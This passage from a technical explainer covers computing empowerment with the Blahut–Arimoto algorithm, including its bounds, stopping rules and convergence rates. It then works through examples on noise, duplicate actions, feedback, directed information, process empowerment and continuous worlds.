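is the divergence of sequence $a$'s outcomes from the average outcome distribution. The whole update is then

$$p(a) \leftarrow \frac{p(a)\,\exp d(a)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b p(b)\,\exp d(b)$$

Probability shifts from sequences whose outcomes resemble the average to sequences with more distinctive outcomes. As a sequence gains probability, the average moves towards that sequence's outcomes, so its $d(a)$ falls and the gain slows. The average of $d(a)$ under $p$ is the mutual information.

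*A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* gives these two steps for empowerment and calls the decoder an inverse dynamics model because it predicts the actions from the later state. Jung and colleagues use the combined update.

### From one-step dynamics to empowerment

The program below takes the one-step transition probabilities and returns the empowerment of one state in bits.

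```
input: P[s][a][t]  probability of state t after action a in state s
       s0          the state to evaluate
       n           the horizon
       tol         the tolerance, in bits

# build the channel, one row per action sequence
for each sequence i = (a1, ..., an):
    w = all probability on s0
    for each action a in the sequence, in order:
        new_w[t] = sum over s of w[s] * P[s][a][t]
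        w = new_w
    row[i] = w, adding together states with the same sensor reading

# start from the uniform distribution
m = number of sequences
p[i] = 1/m for every i

repeat:
    r[y] = sum over i of p[i] * row[i][y]
    d[i] = sum over y of row[i][y] * log2(row[i][y] / r[y])
           (skip any y where row[i][y] = 0)
    Z     = sum over i of p[i] * 2^d[i]
    lower = log2(Z)
    upper = largest d[i]
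    p[i]  = p[i] * 2^d[i] / Z
until upper - lower < tol

return lower, upper, p
```

The loop over sequences makes the program slow at long horizons because each extra step multiplies the number of rows by the number of actions.

The logarithm and the exponential must use the same base, so $\log_2$ goes with $2^{d}$ and the natural logarithm with $e^{d}$. In *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels*, Tavakoli, Nguyen and Bose (2026) define all logarithms as base 2 but write the update with exp. Taken literally, this update raises every correction factor to the power 1.44. The optimum stays the same, but the derivation above no longer guarantees that each update is an improvement, and $\log Z$ can no longer be read as a bound.

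### The stay/go example by hand

Start with both actions equally likely. The agent then moves with probability 0.25 and remains in its cell with probability 0.75, so

$$d(\text{stay}) = \log_2\frac{1}{0.75} = 0.415, \qquad d(\text{go}) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.75} = 0.208$$

Their average is 0.311 bits, the mutual information of the uniform choice. One update takes five lines of arithmetic:

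| | Stay | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| $d$ in bits | 0.415 | 0.208 |
| $2^{d}$ | 1.333 | 1.155 |
| Old probability × $2^{d}$ | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| New probability | 0.536 | 0.464 |

The fourth line adds up to $Z = 1.244$, and dividing by $Z$ gives the last line. Repeating the calculation moves $p(\text{go})$ steadily towards 0.4:

| Updates made | $p(\text{go})$ | Mutual information | $\log_2 Z$ | Largest $d$ |
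|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.3113 | 0.3150 | 0.4150 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.3175 | 0.3191 | 0.3809 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.3201 | 0.3208 | 0.3590 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.3212 | 0.3215 | 0.3452 |
| 4 | 0.416 | 0.3216 | 0.3217 | 0.3365 |
| 15 | 0.400 | 0.3219 | 0.3219 | 0.3220 |

Without noise, each sequence has a single outcome and the algorithm finishes in one update. In this case $d(a)$ is the logarithm of $1/r(s')$ for that outcome, so the update gives each of the $N$ reachable outcomes a total probability of $1/N$. In the corner of the nine-cell room, the uniform choice puts 3/5 of the probability on remaining in the corner. One update reduces this to 1/3 and gives $\log_2 Z = \log_2 3$. The program above therefore also works for noise-free worlds, although counting the reachable outcomes is quicker.

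### Bounds on both sides

In every row of the longer table, the capacity of 0.3219 bits lies between the last two columns. The capacity lies between these two values for every channel, so the program can always use them to calculate its largest possible error.

The lower bound comes from the two alternating steps. Let $p_k$ be the source after $k$ updates and $Z_k$ the sum computed from it. Choosing the best source for the current decoder raises $F$ from $I(p_k)$ to $\log Z_k$. Choosing the best decoder for the new source then raises it to $I(p_{k+1})$. Hence

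$$I(p_k) \le \log Z_k \le I(p_{k+1}) \le C$$

This chain also proves that the mutual information never decreases from one update to the next. At the first step of the example, it shows that the capacity is at least 0.315 bits.

For the upper bound, let $p^*$ be a source that attains the capacity, and $r^*$ its outcome distribution. Averaging the current $d(a)$ over $p^*$ gives

$$\sum_a p^*(a)\,d(a) = C + D(r^*\|r)$$

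which follows from multiplying and dividing by $r^*(s')$ inside the logarithm. The right-hand side is at least $C$, and an average cannot exceed its largest term, so $C \le \max_a d(a)$. At the first step this is 0.415 bits.

The argument works for any distribution $r$ over outcomes, even a guess, as long as the maximum is taken over every sequence. Chiang and Boyd (2004), in *Geometric Programming Duals of Channel Capacity and Rate Distortion*, derived bounds of this kind from the dual of the capacity problem, a second optimisation problem whose solutions give upper bounds on the capacity. The lowest upper bound over all choices of $r$ equals the capacity. It is the radius in the theorem of Ji and colleagues, where $r^*$ is the middle distribution.

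### How to recognise the optimum

A source $p$ attains the capacity if and only if

$$d(a) = C \ \text{ whenever } p(a) > 0, \qquad d(a) \le C \ \text{ whenever } p(a) = 0$$

This test is known as the Kuhn–Tucker condition, and Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues (2020) build on it in *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*. Most of the proof of this condition follows from the bounds above.

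Suppose a source passes the test for some number, which need not be known in advance to be the capacity. Its mutual information is the average of $d(a)$ over the sequences in use, so it equals that number, as does the largest $d(a)$. The capacity is at least the mutual information and at most the largest $d(a)$, so all three are equal and the source is optimal.

Conversely, suppose $p$ is optimal, so $I(p) = C$. Since $\log Z$ lies between $I(p)$ and $C$, it equals both. The difference $\log Z - I(p)$ is the divergence between $p$ and its update, so this divergence is zero and the update leaves $p$ unchanged. Therefore $\exp d(a) = Z$, and hence $d(a) = C$, for every sequence in use. Transferring a little probability to an unused sequence $b$ changes the mutual information at a rate of $d(b) - C$. If this rate were positive, a small transfer would raise the mutual information above its maximum,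 so $d(b) \le C$.

At $p(\text{go}) = 0.4$ the agent moves one time in five. The divergence is $\log_2(1/0.8)$ for "stay" and $\tfrac12\log_2(0.5/0.2) + \tfrac12\log_2(0.5/0.8)$ for "go", and both equal $\log_2(5/4) \approx 0.322$ bits. The test also shows which new actions would raise the empowerment. An action "hesitate" that moves the agent one time in four has $d = 0.011$ bits, which is below 0.322, so adding it does not change the empowerment. An action "jump" that moves the agent three times in four has $d = 1.011$ bits, so adding it raises the empowerment, to 0.558 bits. The optimal source then gives "go" probability zero.

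### When to stop

The safest rule is to stop when the upper and lower bounds differ by less than the tolerance. In *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, Pinto and Ribeiro (2026) apply the algorithm to a channel that randomly drops bits. They stop when no input's probability has grown by more than a given factor in the last update. The two rules are equivalent because the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is $d(a) - \log Z$, and its largest value is the gap between the bounds.

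Jung and colleagues stop when the estimate changes by less than a threshold between iterations, or after a fixed number of iterations. In the stay/go example, with a threshold of 0.0001 bits, the change rule stops after six updates, when the estimate is less than 0.00005 bits below the capacity. The gap rule needs fifteen updates for the same tolerance, mainly because the upper bound falls slowly.

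However, a small change shows only that progress is slow, which can happen far from the maximum. Suppose the floor is so slippery that "go" works once in a hundred tries. The capacity is then 0.00532 bits, and the uniform choice gives 0.00502. The first update adds only 0.0000034 bits. A change rule with a threshold of 0.00001 bits would stop there, although the remaining error of 0.0003 bits is about thirty times the threshold. The bounds at that point are about 0.0050 and 0.0072 bits, so the gap rule would continue and need more than 800 updates to reach the same tolerance.

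An error of 0.0003 bits hardly matters if other states have values of 2 or 3 bits, but it does if all the states being compared have almost no empowerment, because the error is then 6% of the value.

### How many updates it takes

Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, present a short proof of the basic guarantee, following Arimoto's original argument. They track the divergence from an optimal source $p^*$ to the current one. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over $p^*$ gives

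$$D(p^*\|p_k) - D(p^*\|p_{k+1}) = (C - \log Z_k) + D(r^*\|r_k)$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so no update increases the divergence from the optimum. Adding up the first $K$ updates shows that the errors $C - \log Z_k$ together cannot exceed the divergence at the start. For a uniform start over $m$ sequences this is $\log m - H(p^*)$. Since $\log Z_k$ never falls, the last error is the smallest, and it is therefore at most the average:

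$$C - \log Z_{K-1} \le \frac{\log m - H(p^*)}{K}$$

This is Arimoto's bound, and it is why the algorithm is usually said to converge at a rate of $O(1/k)$. It holds for every finite channel but is often very pessimistic. In the stay/go example, it guarantees an error below 0.0073 bits after four updates, but the actual error is 0.0005 bits. For 3,125 sequences and a tolerance of 0.0001 bits, it allows for up to 116,000 updates.

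The bound covers only the lower estimate, but the upper estimate also converges to the capacity. This is because the terms $D(r^*\|r_k)$ have a finite sum, so the outcome distribution approaches $r^*$, where no $d(a)$ exceeds $C$. The gap rule therefore always stops the algorithm eventually.

Convergence is often much faster. In the stay/go example, the distance of $p(\text{go})$ from 0.4 runs 0.100, 0.064, 0.041, 0.026, 0.016, shrinking by a nearly constant factor at each iteration. Nakagawa and colleagues give a formula for this factor in terms of the channel and its optimal source, which gives 0.625 here. This convergence is exponential, but exponential convergence can still be slow. For the floor where "go" works once in a hundred tries, the same formula gives a factor of 0.994.

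They also worked out when exponential convergence fails. Their three examples share two inputs, with outcome probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, and differ only in the third:

| Third input's outcome probabilities | Its optimal probability | Its $d$ at the optimum | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.138 | equal to $C$ | exponential |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 (rounded) | 0 | equal to $C$ | slower |
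| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0 | below $C$ | exponential |

Convergence is slow when the optimal source leaves out an input whose $d(a)$ equals $C$. Each update multiplies an input's probability by $\exp d(a)/Z$. If $d(a)$ is below $C$ at the optimum, this factor settles below 1 and the probability shrinks quickly; for "hesitate" the factor is about 0.81. If $d(a)$ equals $C$, the factor approaches 1, and the probability of the unused input falls only roughly as $1/k$. Deleting that input would leave the capacity unchanged and restore exponential convergence, but identifying it requires knowing the optimum.

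The proof of the $1/k$ rate is incomplete. Nakagawa and colleagues proved it for a simplified update that keeps only the first two orders of the Taylor expansion, and compared this with the real algorithm numerically. Even for the simplified update, their general result covers only some starting points. *On a Proof of the Convergence Speed of a Second-order Recurrence Formula* (2022) extends the proof under four assumptions, but only a very small fraction of the channels it examined satisfied them. If no unused input has $d(a)$ below $C$, the mutual information converges to the capacity as $1/k^2$ when the source converges as $1/k$.

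Fasoulakis and colleagues claim a stronger guarantee for the capacity of every channel: the number of updates needed to come within a fixed $\varepsilon$ of the capacity grows only as $\log(\log m/\varepsilon)$. However, the constant multiplying this logarithm depends on $\varepsilon$. Their proof shows that the error shrinks by some fixed factor per update until it reaches $\varepsilon$, but it only guarantees a factor of $1 - \varepsilon/\log m$, which is very close to 1 when $\varepsilon$ is small. With that factor, the number of updates is about $(\log m/\varepsilon)\log(\log m/\varepsilon)$, which is no better than Arimoto's bound. The result therefore describes how the error shrinks for a fixed tolerance, but gives no reason to expect that a tighter tolerance would need few extra updates.

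Work from 2026 has not changed the general guarantee for capacity. *Algorithms for Computing the Petz-Augustin Capacity* (2026) notes that treating the algorithm as mirror descent, a standard optimisation method, gives the same $1/k$ rate. Han and Li (2026) prove exponential convergence in *Convergence Analysis of the Quantum Blahut-Arimoto Algorithm and the Contraction Coefficient*, but for a quantum quantity, the coherent information of certain channels. Wang (2026) derives explicit convergence factors in *Relaxation Kernel, Spectral Dissipation, and Global Convergence of Blahut–Arimoto Dynamics*, but for the rate–distortion problem, the problem of how far data can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy. A related algorithm solves that problem, and its rates do not carry over to empowerment.

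Several variants take longer steps. Yu (2009), in *Squeezing the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm for faster convergence*, constructed versions that still improve with every update and have provably better convergence rates. *Computing Capacity-Cost Functions for Continuous Channels in Wasserstein Space* (2025) describes an update with an adjustable step size. A step size of 1 gives the classical algorithm, and a well-chosen larger one can speed it up. The mismatched bases in the formula of Tavakoli and colleagues happen to have a similar effect. In the stay/go example, they would move $p(\text{go})$ from 0.5 to 0.448 in one update, which is closer to the optimum than the 0.464 that the correct formula gives.

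### Several optimal sources

When several sources attain the capacity, they form a convex set, as Fasoulakis and colleagues note, so any mixture of two optimal sources is also optimal. They all produce the same outcome distribution $r^*$. If two of them produced different distributions, their mixture would have mutual information above the capacity, because entropy is strictly concave.

Nakagawa and colleagues prove that the optimal source is unique if the rows of the channel table are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Empowerment channels often fail this condition. The nine-cell room, for example, has 25 two-step sequences but only nine outcomes, so its 25 rows of nine numbers cannot be linearly independent. The theorems on exponential convergence therefore do not cover most multi-step empowerment channels, but Arimoto's bound still applies to them.

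When several sources are optimal, the starting point determines which one the algorithm reaches. Two sequences with identical rows have the same $d(a)$ at every update, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. In the corner of the room, north, west and stay end with probability 1/9 each if the algorithm starts from a uniform source. If stay had started with twice the probability of each of the other two, it would end with 1/6, and they would end with 1/12 each. The empowerment is the same in both cases, so the way the returned source divides probability among duplicates has no meaning.

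### Why no starting probability may be zero

The update multiplies each sequence's probability by a finite factor, so a sequence that starts with probability zero stays at zero. The algorithm then converges to the capacity of the smaller channel without that sequence.

If the slippery-floor program starts with $p(\text{go}) = 0$, the outcome is certain, so $d(\text{stay}) = 0$, $Z = 1$ and the update changes nothing. A program with the change rule would stop immediately and report an empowerment of zero. The upper bound shows the error as long as it includes "go", because that action can lead to an outcome that has zero probability under the current source, which makes $d(\text{go})$ infinite. Starting from the uniform distribution, or any other that gives every sequence a nonzero probability, avoids the problem.

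In exact arithmetic, a positive probability stays positive, but a computer rounds very small numbers to zero. Rounding could therefore permanently remove a sequence that loses probability early and would have recovered later. Storing $\log p(a)$ instead of $p(a)$ largely avoids this, and Pinto and Ribeiro compute their update in logarithms for numerical stability. Deliberately setting a probability to zero is harmless when it removes a duplicate. In the corner of the room, for example, north and west have the same effect as stay, so a program can leave them out as long as it keeps stay.

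### What "exact" means

Most channel capacities have infinitely many decimals, so a digital computer can only approximate them. Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity Achieving Input Distributions* that even a channel with two inputs and two outputs, which flips its input with a fixed probability, generally has a transcendental capacity, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The value for stay and go, $\log_2(5/4)$, is also transcendental, so its decimals never end or repeat even though it has a short formula.

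An *exact* value of empowerment is therefore correct to a chosen tolerance for the channel supplied. The two bounds guarantee this tolerance, which can be as small as the computer's arithmetic allows. If the program reports the lower bound, the true value is at most one tolerance higher. Reporting the midpoint of the bounds halves the largest possible error. Methods that estimate the channel from random samples, or replace the decoder with a neural network, have further errors that these bounds do not measure.

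The certificate does not cover mistakes in the table. If "go" works 60% of the time but the programmer entered 50%, the true empowerment is 0.407 bits, and the program will report 0.322 bits however small the tolerance. That error of ten percentage points in one row shifts the result by 0.085 bits, more than 800 times a tolerance of 0.0001 bits.

The right tolerance depends on how the empowerment values will be used. A greedy agent needs only the order of its options. Once one option's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, further updates cannot change the choice. If two states have equal empowerment, their bounds will overlap at every tolerance, so the program needs a separate rule for ties.

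## Noise, duplicate actions and the lack of feedback

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm usually starts with all action sequences equally likely, so the first mutual information it computes is that of an agent acting at random. Stopping there would underestimate empowerment on the slippery floor by only about 0.01 bits. With many actions or long sequences, however, this first value can leave out most of the agent's empowerment.

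### Ninety-nine actions with one outcome

Jung and colleagues see two natural candidates for the distribution over actions, the uniform one and the one that attains capacity. To compare them, they imagine a state where 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one place and the last leads to another.

There is no noise, so the mutual information is the entropy of the outcome. If the agent chooses actions uniformly, it reaches the second place about once in a hundred tries, and the entropy is about 0.05 nats. At capacity the entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, because the agent can choose between two places. Slides from a 2011 talk by Jung and colleagues show a source distribution for a nearly identical case, with half the probability on the one distinct action and the other half shared among the duplicates.

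The uniform value also depends on how the modeller lists the actions. With 999 duplicates instead of 99, the agent can do exactly what it could before, but the uniform value drops to 0.008 nats while capacity stays at 0.69 nats.

This can reverse the order of two states. Suppose another state has 50 actions that aim at one place and 50 that aim at a second, but each action leads to the wrong place a quarter of the time. By symmetry, the uniform choice is optimal here and gives 0.19 bits (0.13 nats), the value that *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) reports for a binary signal that flips with probability 1/4. An agent that ranked states by uniform mutual information would prefer this unreliable state to the one with 99 duplicates, where it can pick either place without error.

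### Traps and long horizons

Longer sequences create duplicates even when all the single actions differ. The three-state world of Jung and colleagues has two actions, A and D. In state 1, A keeps the agent in place with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it to state 2, while D moves it to state 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to state 3. In state 2, A keeps the agent in place and D moves it to state 3. The agent can never leave state 3.

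The table gives their effective numbers of outcomes. State 3 has a value of 1 throughout.

| Horizon | State 1, uniform | State 1, capacity | State 2, uniform | State 2, capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.17 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 2.10 | 1.45 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 2.05 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 2 |

Of the 32 sequences of five actions, only repeating A five times keeps the agent in state 2, and the other 31 end in state 3, the trap. An agent that picks sequences uniformly therefore nearly always ends up in the trap, and the effective number drops to 1.14. The source distribution gives the safe sequence a probability of 1/2, so the effective number stays at 2.

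At five steps, states 1 and 2 have almost the same empowerment, but choosing uniformly among action sequences gives state 1 more than twice as many nats as state 2. Most of the difference comes from how many sequences end in state 3.

The capacity of state 1 rises to 2.17 at two steps and then falls. Its two-step channel is:

| Sequence | Ends in state 1 | Ends in state 2 | Ends in state 3 | Optimal probability |
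|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A, D | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
| D, A | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |

The optimal source leaves out A, D because D, A is a more reliable way of reaching state 2. After five As, the agent is in state 1 with a probability of only 0.59. Otherwise it is in state 2, which is also the most likely result of one D followed by four As. These two sequences become harder to tell apart as the horizon grows, and the effective number falls towards 2. With noise, a longer horizon can lower empowerment, which never happens on a noiseless grid where the agent can stay put.

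### Overlapping outcomes

Suppose that an agent has two actions, each with two equally likely outcomes. Knowing the action always leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome. The empowerment depends on how many outcomes the two actions share:

| Shared outcomes | Entropy of the outcome | Uncertainty left by the action | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
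| Both | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The amount of noise is the same in all three rows, so only the overlap lowers the empowerment. (In a continuous simulation without noise, different actions hardly ever overlap exactly, and so modellers add some noise on purpose, as in the pendulum experiments described later.)

Capdepuy gives an example with three actions. An agent is at one end of a line of three cells but doesn't know which end. Moving left puts it in the left or middle cell, staying leaves it in the left or right cell, and moving right puts it in the middle or right cell. Each pair of actions shares one outcome. The capacity is $\log_2 3 - 1$, or 0.58 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three actions that share none. If the agent knew which end it was at, it would have two distinct outcomes and a capacity of 1 bit. The uncertainty here comes from the agent's ignorance, but chance could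 produce the same channel.

### The taxi grid

Jung and colleagues also computed exact values for the taxi domain, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. A taxi drives around a five-by-five grid with internal walls and four marked cells. A passenger waits at one marked cell and wants to go to another. A state consists of the taxi's cell, the passenger's position (one of the four marked cells or the taxi) and the destination, so there are 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

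The taxi has six actions: four moves, "pick up" and "drop off". Each move has a 20% chance of error, which the slides describe as a deviation to the left or right. Picking up works only in the passenger's cell, and dropping off only at the destination with the passenger on board. Otherwise these two actions do nothing. After a successful drop-off, the taxi jumps to the centre of the grid and a new passenger appears at random.

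Three steps allow 216 action sequences. The three-step values ranged from about 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or roughly 5 to 16 effective outcomes. Corners generally scored low and central cells high, as in an empty room. But a waiting passenger raised the scores of its own cell and of cells up to two steps away, from which the taxi can still arrive and pick up within three steps. With the passenger on board, the destination and nearby cells scored higher instead.

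Empowerment rises where the taxi can pick up or drop off a passenger because these actions add new outcomes. Near a waiting passenger, the taxi can end in the same cell with the passenger either on board or still waiting. The next passenger is chosen at random after a drop-off, but no other action leads to the resulting states, so a drop-off can still be identified from its outcome. The increase was larger for drop-offs than for pick-ups, which Jung and colleagues attribute to the jump to the centre after a drop-off.

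The raised cells are the subgoals of the taxi's usual task, although the calculation used no reward. A taxi that greedily followed empowerment probably would not come close to solving the task under these rules, although the slides suggest it could. Once the passenger is on board, the destination is too far away for a three-step sequence to include a drop-off. Picking up therefore removes the choice between having the passenger and not having them until the taxi gets close to the destination, which lowers the three-step value. A strictly greedy taxi would drive to the passenger and then wait there by choosing "drop off", which would have no effect.

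### Action sequences fixed in advance

All the values so far are open loop, meaning the agent fixes its whole action sequence before the first step. A two-step world shows how much open-loop values can miss. In the first step, chance puts the agent on the left or the right with equal probability, whatever it does. In the second, the agent chooses up or down. From the left, up leads to cell X and down to cell Y, and from the right the outcomes are swapped. The final sensor reading shows the cell but not which side the agent came from.

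Every fixed action sequence ends in X half the time and Y the other half, so all rows of the channel are identical and the open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that looks at its sensor after the first step can reach X every time by going up from the left and down from the right, or reach Y every time by doing the opposite. It can choose between two certain outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

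If the agent is more likely to land on one side than the other, a fixed sequence can bet on the likelier side:

| Chance of landing on the right | Open loop | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.10 | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.25 | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.50 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A 10% chance of landing on the unexpected side already removes almost half of the open-loop value.

The lamp switch that works in opposite ways in different rooms is a one-step version of this world, but with the lamp the agent only needs to know in advance which kind of room it is in. Capdepuy calls information the agent has before it starts *context* and information that arrives along the way *feedback*. In the two-step world, even complete knowledge of the starting state doesn't help, because the random event happens after the agent starts.

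The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can handle feedback if each row of the channel represents a plan instead of a sequence. A plan specifies a first action and then a next action for each possible sensor reading. In the two-step world there are eight plans, and the algorithm returns 1 bit. The number of plans grows much faster than the number of sequences. With five actions and five possible readings after the first step, there are 15,625 two-step plans but only 25 sequences.

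### Directed information

Most work on feedback has changed the information measure instead of listing plans. Once actions can depend on sensor readings, the ordinary mutual information between them includes influence in both directions. Suppose the agent in the two-step world always steers to X. Its second action reveals which side it was on, so its actions and readings share 1 bit. But the agent always ends in the same cell, so that bit comes from the world's influence on the agent.

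Capdepuy's remedy was *directed information*, which James Massey had introduced in 1990 for communication channels with feedback. For actions $A_1,\dots,A_n$ and the readings $S_1,\dots,S_n$ that follow them, it is

$$I(A \to S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,S_t \mid S_1,\dots,S_{t-1})$$

Each term measures how much information the actions so far provide about the next reading, beyond what the earlier readings provide. For the agent that always steers to X, both terms are zero. If it tosses a coin to decide between X and Y, the second term is 1 bit. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) restates a conservation law under which ordinary mutual information equals the directed information from actions to readings plus a matching quantity from readings to later actions.

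Empowerment with feedback is then the largest directed information that any rule for choosing actions can achieve, including rules that react to readings. Besides letting the agent react, this definition changes the outcome to include every reading. In the two-step world, an agent that fixes its actions in advance also reaches 1 bit of directed information, because the side and the final cell together reveal what it did.

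Capdepuy's formula for the final reading alone has the same property. For two steps it is

$$I(A_1;S_2) + I(A_2;S_2 \mid S_1,A_1)$$

Capdepuy writes that without feedback one can leave $S_1$ out of the second term, which would restore ordinary mutual information. This fails in the two-step world. If the second action is random and fixed in advance, the term is 1 bit with $S_1$ and 0 bits without it. The formula therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of feedback. Capdepuy did not pursue this, and the rest of his thesis uses single steps or channels without feedback.

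In later work, Abel and colleagues consider directed information the appropriate starting point for empowerment and extend the definition to any window of actions and any window of observations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply directed information to the whole sequence of states. They show that the result is never below the open-loop value for the final state and equals it in their noise-free example. Usage remains mixed. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) presents both the open-loop and directed versions, while *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still defines empowerment by open-loop sequences.

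### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, chose a different quantity. They keep the final reading as the outcome but treat the whole history before it, both actions and readings, as the input:

$$E_{PR}(s) = \max I(S_n;\,A_1,\dots,A_n,S_1,\dots,S_{n-1} \mid s)$$

Process empowerment is a maximum over all rules that choose each action from the history so far. An extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds this maximum. One step updates the decoder, which now infers a whole history from the final reading, and the other updates a separate rule for each time step. Without noise, process empowerment equals open-loop empowerment, because the agent can predict every reading from its actions.

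With noise, process empowerment can be much larger than the agent's control. If the sensor reports the full state, the last state and the last action contain everything the history can reveal about the outcome, so

$$E_{PR}(s) = \max\big[H(S_n) - H(S_n \mid S_{n-1},A_n)\big]$$

Only the noise in the last step is subtracted. Earlier noise that the agent has observed stays in the first term and counts as influence.

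The next table compares the measures, in bits, for two steps in three worlds: the left–right world, the slippery floor with the actions stay and go, and a world where chance puts the agent on the left or right and it remains there whatever it does.

| Measure | Left–right world | Slippery floor | No control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop, final cell | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Plans with feedback, final cell | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
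| Directed information, both readings | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Process empowerment | 1 | 1.16 | 1 |

With feedback, an agent on the slippery floor can go, then stay if that worked or go again if it didn't. This plan takes it exactly one cell along with probability 3/4, while no fixed sequence does so more than half the time. This raises empowerment from 0.56 to 0.63 bits. Process empowerment is almost twice as high, because the random result of the first "go" remains visible in the final cell. In the third world, the agent has no influence, yet its process empowerment is 1 bit.

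Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes noise from the process. They describe a purer version that leaves the intermediate readings out of the logarithm, but had no comparable algorithm for it.

Their main experiment uses a grid called Windy Bridge. A narrow area on the left leads to a three-cell bridge with water on both sides and a large open area beyond it. The agent can move in four directions, but with probability $\alpha$ the wind sends it to a random neighbouring cell instead. An agent that falls into the water can do nothing more, so its empowerment there is zero.

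In the published maps, with $\alpha = 0.3$, open-loop empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge and rises again on the far side, so an agent that climbs these values stays on the left. Process empowerment rises all the way across. Without wind, the two measures have the same average over all states. Both averages fall as the wind gets stronger, and the gap between them widens.

Some of that gap must reflect real control, since an agent that sees where the wind has taken it can correct its course. Some may come from wind that the agent only observed, and the averages do not separate the two. Computing the capacity over plans on the same bridge would show how much of the gap is due to feedback.

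The other two experiments test the agent's behaviour. The agent has a velocity that it can only change gradually, and a simple controller that ignores obstacles and noise sometimes overrides its choices. In Hallway, the controller pushes the agent to the right, towards a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Without noise, both open-loop and process empowerment guide the agent around it. At a noise level of 0.2 or more, only process empowerment does. In Race, the controller drives the agent around a track and pushes it off at some points. At a noise level of 0.25, open-loop empowerment almost always fails to keep the agent on the track, while process empowerment still works well.

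These results suggest that process empowerment can be a useful guide even though it overstates control. But Tiomkin and colleagues designed the experiments to highlight the difference between the two measures, and they present sample paths instead of success rates.

### How often feedback matters

In a footnote to their 2013 survey, Salge and two colleagues guessed that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios, qualitatively or quantitatively, and would take much more computation. Salge and one of those colleagues, Polani, later wrote the 2025 paper with Tiomkin.

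In a world without noise, feedback does not change empowerment over the final state, because the agent's readings are predictable and a plan that reacts to them is equivalent to a fixed sequence of actions. The mazes and boxes of 2005 had no noise, so the success of open-loop values there is not evidence about noisy worlds. Tiomkin and colleagues describe the noisy worlds in earlier studies as "forgiving", meaning that more noise gradually lowered the values without changing the overall picture.

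Ignoring feedback matters little on the slippery floor. Feedback raises two-step empowerment there by 12%, and on a long floor the increase is the same in every cell, so a greedy agent would make the same choices with either measure. In the left–right world, the agent has complete control with feedback and none without it, because the best second action depends on what chance did in the first step and a wrong guess leads to the opposite result. On the bridge, a wrong guess can be fatal. Only some cells are near the water, so ignoring feedback also changes which cells a greedy agent prefers.

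The guess may still hold for "most scenarios", since a few worlds built as counterexamples don't establish how common such worlds are. But it is unreliable for any particular noisy world, especially one with narrow passages or irreversible mistakes. Tiomkin and colleagues also expect feedback to matter when several agents interact, because each must respond to the others. They tested this only with a substitute for a second agent, the controller that sometimes pushes the car off the track.

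## Why balanced, unstable poses score highly

Pendulums, bicycles and poles on carts have positions and speeds that vary continuously, and their simulators usually contain no noise. In such a world, two different action sequences almost never end in exactly the same state, so in nearly every starting state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences. A cart that can push left or right at each of ten steps has 1,024 sequences, so its empowerment is 10 bits whether its pole is upright or about to fall.

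Empowerment can be infinite when actions are continuous. Salge and colleagues describe a channel that copies a real number from the actuator to the sensor without error. A real number can hold any amount of information, so this channel has infinite capacity.

To get useful values, the modeller has to decide how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. Modellers usually do this by dividing the outcomes into bins or adding noise.

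### Bins or added noise

Dividing a continuous world into bins gives a table that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can use directly, but the bin boundaries can create differences in empowerment that the world doesn't have. Suppose an agent on a line can move 0.2 left or right, and the modeller rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, the moves end at 1.3 and 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0, both moves round to 1, so the agent has none. Salge and colleagues use an example like this one and call the difference a pure artefact, because the line is the same everywhere. The difference would be real only if the agent's own sensor rounded this way.

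Too few bins group clearly different outcomes together, while too many give almost every sequence its own bin and return empowerment to its maximum everywhere. If the modeller estimates the table from samples, narrow bins also contain few samples each, so chance differences between sequences look like control.

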